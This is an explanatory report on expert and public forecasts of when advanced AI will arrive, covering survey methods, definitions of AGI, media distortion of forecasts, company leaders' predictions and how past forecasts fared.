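# Expert Forecasts of When Advanced AI Will Arrive, and What the Public Hears of Them

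## What is an AI timeline, and how could a forecast reach the public?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually the level at which machines can do most of the mental work that people do. Researchers have made such forecasts since the field began in the 1950s, but for decades few people outside it paid attention. Interest grew sharply after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The forecasts now appear in government planning, company announcements and the evening news, and they vary widely. Some heads of technology companies say machines have already reached that level, while some researchers do not expect it until the next century.

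Few members of the public see a forecast in its original form. They hear about it through the news or social media, often as a single year with a name attached. Researchers can test whether that year matches what experts believe and whether hearing it makes people more worried. Those tests only make sense if we know what a timeline contains and how it can change before it reaches the public.

### One belief, three headlines

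Most forecasters spread their belief over many years and state it as probabilities. An imaginary forecaster might give human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2090. One newspaper could print "Human-level AI could arrive by 2028, expert says", another "Expert expects human-level AI around 2040", and a third "Human-level AI may be 60 years away". Each headline reflects something she believes, but readers of the first and the last would come away with dates about six decades apart.

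Her belief is also lopsided. She puts 40% of her probability on the twelve years from 2028 to 2040 and another 40% on the fifty years from 2040 to 2090, so a year in the earlier period is, on average, about four times as likely as a year in the later one. The 10% she puts after 2090 includes the chance that human-level AI never comes. Her median year, the one by which she thinks arrival is as likely as not, is 2040, but her single most likely year (the mode) is probably well before that. A reporter who confuses the median with the mode will wrongly think she has changed her mind.

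Surveys collect beliefs in this form. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known one, run by the research group AI Impacts. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Half receive the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and fill in the years, while the other half receive the years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and fill in the probabilities. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, then average all the curves. Journalists tend to quote the year at which the average curve crosses 50%. This figure is closely related to a median forecast, the middle answer of a group, but the two can differ. People given fixed years also give systematically later dates than those given fixed probabilities, and Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate.

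### What is supposed to arrive

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) broadly means AI that matches people across most mental work, but specific definitions differ. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, lists eight. One requires a system to do most economically valuable work at or above human level, another requires it to match the best human professionals at virtually all mental tasks, and another requires it to change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

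The AI Impacts surveys use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Its definition dates back to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which requires machines to do every task, without help, both better than people and at a lower cost. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) uses the same initials for human-level machine intelligence, a looser standard that requires machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019.

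Small differences in the wording of these definitions can move a date by decades. Suppose machines can do all office work but cannot yet install the wiring in a new house. They might count as AGI, and perhaps pass the 90% test, but they would fail the "every task" test for HLMI. If the last few physical jobs take another thirty years to automate, two forecasters who agree about every technical fact will give dates thirty years apart when one is predicting AGI and the other HLMI.

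Wording seems to affect forecasts even when the thresholds are nearly the same. The AI Impacts surveys define full automation of labour as the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so full automation should arrive with HLMI or soon after, yet respondents put the two roughly seventy years apart. Grace and colleagues cannot explain the gap. They suggest that having to name particular jobs first, as the automation questions require, may change people's answers, or that respondents picture employers replacing their staff, although the instructions read "Think feasibility, not adoption". This is an easy mistake to make, and Sarma and colleagues, who had language models draft most of their text and then checked it, also describe full automation as requiring economic deployment.

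Superintelligence is a higher threshold than AGI, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly all mental tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a blog post, sets the threshold at AI that clearly outdoes even the most brilliant people in nine fields out of ten. It gives a 25% chance that AI will reach this level within one year of being able to do 90% of knowledge jobs, a 50% chance within four years and a 75% chance within ten. A forecast for AGI is therefore not a forecast for superintelligence, though headline writers can easily substitute one for the other.

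Forecast dates can also refer to different stages. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it spreads into ordinary products and when it measurably affects jobs, productivity or security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. Factories in the United States took two to four decades to turn electric power into sector-wide productivity gains. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so electrification may be a poor guide to how long AI's effects will take.

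By September 2026, the term "AGI" was so vague that people could claim AGI had already arrived. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AGI was once a term for technical papers and that "its meaning has slipped".

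### Who the experts are

Nobody has a track record of predicting the arrival of AGI, so "expert" here means someone with knowledge of one part of the problem.

Published AI researchers know the technology and have seen how fast their own specialty has advanced. But most have never practised forecasting, which is a separate skill, and a specialist in one kind of algorithm may have no special insight into the whole field. Their average forecast also depends on which researchers are surveyed. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) discusses an earlier, much-cited survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Only 29 of that survey's 170 respondents were among the most cited authors in AI, while 72 came from a conference on AGI, whose attendees had already chosen to work on it.

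The heads of the companies building the most capable AI systems see the next generation of models before anyone else does. They also raise money on the strength of their promises, and people who doubt that AGI is near seldom choose to lead such companies. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that encourages people to work on AI risk, still argues against ignoring these leaders, because they had been among the most accurate about recent progress, although they tended to be too optimistic. That seems right, because a financial interest is a reason to discount a forecast but does not show whether AGI will arrive earlier or later than predicted.

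Forecasters have a skill in prediction that the other groups lack. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, usually about politics and economics. Metaculus, an online platform, pools predictions from anyone who submits them. Superforecasters often know little about AI, while Metaculus users tend to be unusually interested in it. Both groups' success on questions that resolve within a year or two may not carry over to an unprecedented event. A platform also needs a target that somebody can check, and that target may be a poor measure of advanced AI. 80,000 Hours complains that the Metaculus definition of AGI is too strict, because it requires robotics, and too lax, because a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs.

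Economists study how inventions spread through firms and labour markets, and they usually forecast those effects. They have little private knowledge of what the laboratories have built. Policy specialists, who work in government, universities and think tanks, understand how long laws and institutions take to respond. Most of them do not build AI and have no scored forecasts, so their dates probably rely on other people's. Some projects survey several groups side by side. One is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public.

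### From the forecaster to the listener

A forecast starts as a survey result or a spoken remark. A university or company may put it in a press release, a journalist may write a story about it, an editor may write the headline, and a reader may post about it on social media. Someone scrolling past that post may then form a belief from it. Caveats can drop out at any step.

Press releases have been studied most closely in health research. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 releases from leading British universities with the original papers and with 668 news stories. When a release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the stories did too, compared with 18% when the release was accurate. These results make it hard to blame journalists alone, though they don't prove that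 the releases caused the errors and may not apply to AI. Overstated releases did not clearly get more coverage than accurate ones.

Company leaders can speak directly to an audience instead of issuing a press release. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) recounts that at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman said it was not unreasonable to believe that the AGI era had begun, and that people might one day look back on the model as its start. He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", and that line made the headlines. A later headline, Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), omitted his hedge and attributed his view to the company.

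Coverage of the scenario *AI 2027* shows how a spread of probabilities can be misreported. The scenario, from the AI Futures Project, describes AI systems that build ever smarter successors, with human extinction as one possible ending. In January 2026 newspapers reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had pushed his dates back. The Irish Examiner's headline was *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The team objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Several newspapers had compared the old most likely year with newer figures based on medians, the same mistake a reader could make with the imaginary forecaster's numbers. Kokotajlo's dates had moved later, but by less than the comparison implied. The team also accepted some responsibility, since it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very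 prominently. The Irish Examiner's article did quote Kokotajlo as saying "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published", but readers had to go beyond the headline to find this.

Many people do not read past the headline. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) covers more than 35 million public Facebook posts from 2017 to 2020, in which people shared about 75% of the forwarded links without opening them. Those who do read the article may still be misled by its headline. In experiments reported in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2014), misleading headlines affected what readers remembered of an article and what they inferred from it, partly because readers struggled to correct their first impression.

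### What coverage can do to a listener

News can affect how people think about AI without changing when they expect advanced AI to arrive. Agenda-setting is the effect of coverage on which issues people think are important. For example, a month of front-page stories about AI might lead more people to rank it among the country's main problems. McCombs and Shaw, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, tested the idea during the 1968 US presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues, and compared the answers with the space and airtime that the voters' news sources gave each issue. The correlation was 0.967. The researchers acknowledged that this did not prove the news had set the voters' priorities.

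Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind as important. AI is salient to a person who answers "AI" when a pollster asks for the country's biggest problem without offering a list. McCombs notes in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media* that editors signal an issue's salience through the lead story, the front page and the size of a headline.

Framing means stressing some aspects of an issue over others, which affects how people respond. "An even chance of human-level AI by 2040" and "an even chance of no human-level AI before 2040" express the same forecast, but the first stresses arrival and the second delay. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, shows how strong the effect can be with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Given a choice between saving 200 for certain and a gamble, 72% of participants chose the certain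 option. When the researchers described that same option as 400 deaths, 22% chose it. Entman adds that frames also work through what they leave out. For example, a story might print 2028 without the 10% probability attached to it.

Source credibility is the trust an audience places in a speaker. A listener may take a forecast of 2030 seriously from a professor but dismiss it from a chief executive who is seeking investors. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students identical articles under the names of trusted or distrusted sources. Opinions moved toward the article in a net 23% of cases with a trusted source and 6.6% with a distrusted one, though the students learned the same facts from both. Over the next four weeks the distrust wore off as students stopped connecting the content with its source, a pattern psychologists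 call the sleeper effect. The main comparison rests on 61 students, but if the pattern holds for AI, people who at first discount a company leader's date may later remember the date and forget why they doubted it.

### Questions that evidence can answer

Whether the public hears what experts say is too broad a question to test at once. It contains four narrower questions, each with its own kind of evidence.

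- Do the public's dates match the experts'? Researchers need to put the same definition, in the same form of question, to both groups.
- Do people know what dates experts give? This concerns a second-order belief, a belief about what another group believes. A person can know the experts' date and reject it, or share it by luck.
- Whose dates do journalists report? Somebody has to count the sources in a large sample of stories and check what became of the probabilities.
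- Do dates change concern? The cleanest test is an experiment that assigns people at random to read different forecasts. Polls before and after a public warning come closer to real life, but other news arrives in the same weeks.

The last question requires care with the word "concern", because when people expect advanced AI, how much they worry about it, and how urgent they think it is can vary independently. An enthusiast may expect AGI next year and look forward to it, while someone who expects it in forty years may dread it and want laws now because laws take so long to write. Pollsters who ask about only one of these can't infer the other two from the answers.

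## What dates do experts and company leaders give?

Comparing the public with the experts requires an expert date, and there are several to choose from. Forecasts differ by decades between groups of experts, and can differ by decades within one group depending on how a survey words the question.

### Researchers who publish on AI

AI Impacts surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the summer of 2022, 738 of them answered. In their combined forecast, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the "every task" standard, had a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. In October 2023, 2,778 answered, and the date for a 50% chance was 2047. Grace and colleagues note that the forecast moved only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060. It then moved thirteen years earlier in about fifteen months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The 2023 respondents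 also gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027.

Full automation of labour, which is defined almost the same way as HLMI, was forecast for 2116. That date has also moved (it was 2136 in the 2016 survey and 2164 in the 2022 survey), but in all three surveys it was more than sixty years after the date for HLMI.

Respondents expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047, but not every job until 2116. Different people answered the two questions, but the researchers assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should hold much the same beliefs. Only the HLMI question, the one about tasks, asked people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Without that assumption, someone who fears a world war could reasonably add a few years to their forecast, but it is hard to see how they would add seventy.

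Question order, one of the explanations Grace and colleagues suggest, seems more likely to matter. Before respondents dated full automation, they had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. A person who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for all jobs. 80,000 Hours suggests that some respondents had in mind jobs like the priesthood, where people may always prefer a human, although they were told to set such advantages aside. If question order is the cause, many respondents had no settled date in mind and based their answers on what the survey had just made them think about.

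Averaging everyone's curves may widen the gap. Suppose 40% of respondents think an event is centuries away, so their curves stay near zero throughout this century. The average curve reaches 50% only once the other 60% are, on average, 83% sure that the event has happened (0.6 × 0.83 ≈ 0.5). A doubtful minority can therefore push the published date decades past the date a typical respondent would give, and asking people to picture a very hard job could easily enlarge that minority. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting and averaging the curves both require judgement calls.

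The two forms of the HLMI question also gave very different dates. The fixed-probabilities form put the 50% point 17 years away, at about 2040, and the fixed-years form put it 34 years away, at about 2057. The familiar 2047 date combines the two.

About 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys like this may attract people who are optimistic about the field. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods partly addresses this concern. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and the team paid respondents and checked who had declined. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were less likely to reply and tended to expect HLMI sooner, so their lower response rate makes the published date slightly too late, if anything.

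I would worry more about the survey's age, were it not for evidence that its respondents were already behind events when they answered.

In 2022, experts expected AI to be able to write simple Python code around 2027. In 2023, they moved that date to 2025, though 80,000 Hours thought AI could perhaps already do it.

The December 2024 survey wave, with more than 1,000 researchers, seems to contain a larger error. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports a median forecast of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematics questions that each carry a $1 million prize. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Researchers have also expected progress too early. Respondents in later surveys gave later dates for 15 of 18 milestones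 that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016.

### The LEAP panel

Newer dates come from the eighth wave of LEAP, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the two-part question. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expect this, assuming it happens.

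AGI here means a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the same article instead requires the system to beat "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This is a higher bar on skill, because a system could outperform 90% of professionals and still be worse than the best one.

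The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that AGI exists. If they do, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The summary "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying each conditional figure by 0.8 accounts for that chance.

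| By | Chance, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, since 50% is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. This estimate is only illustrative, because it assumes that the chance rises evenly between those years. It also combines a median probability with a median year, which may come from different panelists, so it may not match any one panelist's forecast. It still shows that a headline of 2050 would be some years earlier than the experts' answers imply.

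The definition, by contrast, pushes the dates later. A laboratory might have AGI for months before selling it, the price might take longer to fall, and it might take longer still for half of a divided panel to agree that the test had been met. Someone who expects a company to have the first AGI internally in 2040 could give LEAP a date several years later without contradiction.

LEAP panelists also forecast how much AI will have changed society by 2040, using a ten-level scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised. Experts gave on average a 35% chance to level 8, a "technology of the century" like electricity, and another 35% to the two levels above it, which are for changes on the scale of agriculture and the rise of humans. Both figures are well above the roughly 20% chance of agreed AGI by 2039 shown in the table. Some of the difference may come from comparing averages with medians,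 but some experts evidently think AI could transform society without meeting the panel's definition of AGI. Among experts who had also answered in the summer of 2025, the share who thought "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

### One definition, twenty years apart

Metaculus users give much earlier dates. As of February 2026, they put a 25% chance on AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. In 2020, their median forecast was fifty years away. Both of the 2026 dates, however, were two years later than those from a year before.

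Metaculus uses its own four-part definition of AGI, so its 2033 date cannot be compared directly with LEAP's 2050. Other forecasters have used the same definition as Metaculus. In a 2022 tournament, 33 superforecasters gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023 Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters who had studied AI much more closely, gave about 28% by 2030. Both groups had excellent records on other subjects, yet they gave similar odds for dates nearly two decades apart.

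The launch of ChatGPT between the two forecasts explains part of the difference, and Samotsvety's own dates had moved earlier since 2022. The rest probably reflects who takes part. People who think AI will matter soon are more inclined to study it, and studying it may also persuade them that it will matter soon. Nobody can tell from the forecasts alone how large each effect is.

### A survey about method

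For a 2025 report on the future of AI research, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. In a much-quoted result, about 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. The question did not ask when AGI would arrive.

The question is about how AGI might come about, not when. A respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI by 2032, if she expects someone to find the missing idea by then. Another could believe that scaling will work but that building the necessary power stations and chip factories will take until 2060. Anyone who cites the 76% as evidence that AGI is far away must also assume something about how quickly new ideas arrive.

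What counts as "current approaches" also changes over time. Todd lists four drivers of recent progress: training on large amounts of text, reinforcement learning, giving models more computing time to work on an answer, and the software that lets them act as agents. People who answered in 2025 may have been thinking of only the first of these, or of all four.

### What the company leaders have said

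Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI, and uses it for a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that it "could come as early as 2026" but could also take much longer. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away, again warning that it could be considerably further off. His earliest date had moved about a year later in the fifteen months between the essays. He made a more specific forecast in March 2025, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.

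Sam Altman of OpenAI has tended to give dates for stages along the way. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", which could mean the early 2030s or later. In his blog post *Reflections* (January 2025), he wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, but he gave no date in the much-repeated line that OpenAI is confident "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". In October 2025 he announced two internal goals, an AI system able to work as a research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and acknowledged that the company might fail to meet them.

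Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote in March 2024 that AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year". In January 2026, after that date had passed, he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that it might happen by the end of 2026 and no later than 2027.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave the most distant dates of the four. He doubts that scaling is enough and has said that AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs, but during 2025 he still usually put it only five to ten years away.

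These statements describe four different things, and most include "could" or "probably". None comes with a full set of probabilities, so they are more like the first headline about the imaginary forecaster than a survey answer. A leader who says "as early as 2026" may have a median estimate of 2030.

### Are the dates a sales pitch?

Critics attribute the early dates to companies' self-interest. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, argued in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that the promise of imminent AGI helps companies attract money and put off scrutiny of the harms their products already cause. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a similar case in *The AI Con* (2025), and argue that warnings of catastrophe also advertise how powerful the product is supposed to be.

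A company that is losing money has an incentive to forecast that advanced AI will arrive soon. It needs investors to believe in a very large future market, and a date within the life of an investment fund helps it more than a date in 2050.

The usual reply is that leaders have seen unreleased models, and their staff also lend some support to their dates. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, stated that the companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow development deliberately. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, recounts that in September Amodei himself called for a more moderate pace. Asking for ways to slow development would be an unusual way to raise money,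 but Bender and Hanna's argument would cover that too, and employees often own shares.

Arguments about motive cannot settle how accurate the dates are. For that, somebody has to compare old forecasts with what happened.

### How the forecasts turned out

Company leaders do badly when their forecasts are marked pass or fail. The AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent predictions, five of which had come due by September 2026. It marks three as missed: Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, Altman's that agents would join the workforce, and Musk's that a machine would be smarter than any human. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a very small sample. Pass-or-fail marking also treats a forecast that comes true three months late the same as one that is wrong by thirty years.

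Todd measures how far off the forecasts were. Over eighteen months, he finds, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He offers a rule of thumb, that whatever the leaders said would happen in six months took six to eighteen. Some of the forecasts he reviews look like this:

| What was forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
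|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

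Todd's two forecasts were higher than most people's, so the typical panelist missed by more. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he is not a neutral judge. But he does report his own failures, including the 7% chance he gave AI of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027.

LEAP's eighth wave is a cleaner test, because the Forecasting Research Institute published the forecasts itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a software task can be before a model's success rate drops below 80%, measuring length by the time a human expert needs. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR credited a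 preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3 hours and 6 minutes. Within three weeks of the survey opening, the record had made more than four fifths of the gain that experts expected by December.

The same experts gave even odds that AI would reach eight hours by 2030, and superforecasters gave even odds that it would by 2028. Going from 3 hours and 6 minutes to eight hours takes less than one and a half doublings.

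Some forecasts were close. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, covers a separate set of predictions for the end of 2025. The median forecast was about right on two benchmarks, including FrontierMath, and fairly close on two more. It was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Epoch AI thinks that some respondents ignored the existing trend and that others expected companies to keep quiet about high scores. Todd's "almost everyone" is therefore too broad, at least for forecasts one year out. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

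Forecasts can be too early as well. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project predicted faster progress than nearly anyone else had. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised up to about 75%. But the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, less than the roughly $65 billion at which Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure.

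The critics are right that the leaders' dates run early, as their interests would lead us to expect. But the errors on short forecasts are small enough to make the leaders' dates hard to dismiss. Milestones they predicted one or two years ahead mostly arrived months late, while researchers with less commercial interest seem to have missed at least one milestone by decades. This record may not carry over to AGI. If Todd's rule held for longer forecasts, "two years" would mean two to six years, but he tested it on short ones, and reaching a benchmark score is much easier than building a machine that can do most people's jobs.

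### Dates that moved in November 2026

LEAP's experts answered six months before a report that led several well-known forecasters to change their minds. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If AI speeds up AI research, the next systems could arrive sooner and could speed up research further.

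In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Before the report, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of this happening before 2029. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had described their timelines as only slightly shorter than before in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. For comparison, the median respondent to the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033.

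The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match or beat the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes this forecast. He had largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier article, but he argues that they concern only the automation of AI research. An AI that excels at AI research may still lack good data on medicine, law or management, and people who expect a long wait usually cite such obstacles. METR's report contains no evidence on whether those obstacles exist. Tadepalli also suspects that much of Anthropic's acceleration comes from more computing power for experiments, which would make AI's own contribution smaller.

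*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions, including those of many sceptics. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. All of these people chose to speak up, and those who had just changed their minds had the most reason to, so their dates do not show what a broad panel would say today, though they do make LEAP's spring figures look outdated.

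### A fair summary

A journalist with room for one paragraph could describe expert opinion at the end of 2026 like this:

Experts disagree by decades about when AI will match people at most mental work, and nobody has a track record on a question like this. In a spring 2026 survey, the typical expert gave an 80% chance that such AI will be commercially available and widely recognised before 2100, with the probability passing 50% in the 2050s. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, working from a different definition, said 2033. Heads of AI companies generally expect it within a few years. They profit from that belief, and their predicted dates have tended to slip, though mostly by months so far. Since early 2025, AI has advanced faster than most researchers and forecasters predicted, and some who follow it closely now expect AI to outdo human AI researchers in 2027.

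## When does the public expect human-level AI, and is that sooner or later than experts do?

Results vary even more between surveys of the public than between surveys of experts. In 2023, the typical respondent in an American survey expected AGI within two years. In 2024, most respondents in a Swedish survey thought machines would never do every job as well as people. Opinion is unlikely to differ that much between two rich countries a year apart. The researchers asked different questions and treated the answer "never" in opposite ways.

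### The early dates

In 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans about high-level machine intelligence. Their definition was looser than the AI Impacts one. Machines had to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, but they did not have to be cheaper. Respondents gave the probability that such machines would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of the resulting report, gives these answers:

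| By | Median | Middle half of answers | Median among people with a computing or engineering degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 54% | 30% to 70% | 50% |
| 2038 | 70% | 50% to 88% | 70% |
| 2068 | 88% | 70% to 97% | 73% |

Zhang and Dafoe then combined the answers into an average curve, as the AI Impacts team had done with researchers' answers in 2016. The public's curve reached a 50% chance of human-level AI in 2026, thirty-five years before the researchers' curve did, in 2061.

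The earliest year the survey asked about was 2028. The average answer for that year was already 54%, so the 50% point had to be somewhat earlier, and the estimate of 2026 came from the shape of the fitted curve. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, caution that extrapolating backwards like this depends on assumptions about the curve. A safer summary is that Americans in 2018 thought human-level AI was about as likely as not to arrive by 2028.

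The AI researcher Toby Walsh found a smaller gap in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*. According to GovAI, the median expert in his survey gave even odds of human-level AI by 2061, and the median non-expert by 2039. The non-experts were readers of a news article about AI, so they had already shown some interest in the subject.

The earliest dates come from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS), which the Sentience Institute runs to track American opinion on AI and sentience. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes the May to July 2023 wave, which asked when advanced AI would emerge. The median respondent expected AGI in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. In December 2023, Metaculus users expected AGI in about nine years.

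Because people expected advanced AI so soon, the Sentience Institute inferred that policymakers should expect more public support for AI laws in the near future. This assumes that people who expect AI early also see it as urgent, which their answers to a question about dates cannot establish.

### The late dates

For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults to answer a survey online or on paper between June and October 2024, and 1,026 did. Respondents first said whether they thought AI would lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. Only those who thought it would went on to choose a time frame, from "less than 1 year" to "more than 20 years".

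Only 28.4% thought it would ever happen, the lowest figure for any of the six developments the survey asked about. Many of the Swedes did expect AI to have other large effects, with 82.6% expecting major medical breakthroughs and 40.9% expecting mass unemployment.

LEAP allows a more direct comparison because its experts and its public answer the same questions in the same weeks. In the spring 2026 wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The public's median answer was 2037, seven years later than the experts' and nine years later than the superforecasters'. The institute's article on that wave gives AGI dates only for experts and superforecasters, so the public's answer about eight-hour tasks is the closest it has to a public forecast of when AGI will arrive.

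The public's median forecast for the longest task AI could handle at the end of 2026 was 3 hours, close to the forecasts of the other two groups. Together, the public's two medians imply that the record of 1.5 hours would double in about eight months, and that each further doubling would take more than seven years. Few people can hold that view deliberately, so the two medians may come from different people, or respondents may have answered each question without thinking of the other.

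The public also expects AI to spread more slowly and to matter less. Most of the figures below come from the first three waves of LEAP, in 2025, as reported by Murphy and colleagues. The row on companions uses the same panel's answers, as reported in Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The last row, on an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

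| Forecast | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours in which generative AI helps, 2030 | 10% | 18% |
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 12% | 20% |
| AI's score on FrontierMath, 2030 | 50% | 75% |
| Share of sales of new US drugs from drugs AI discovered, 2040 | 15% | 25% |
| Share of US adults using an AI companion daily, 2040 | 20% | 30% |
| Chance that AI is at least a "technology of the century" by 2040 | 43% | 63% |
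| Chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 | 35% | 62% |

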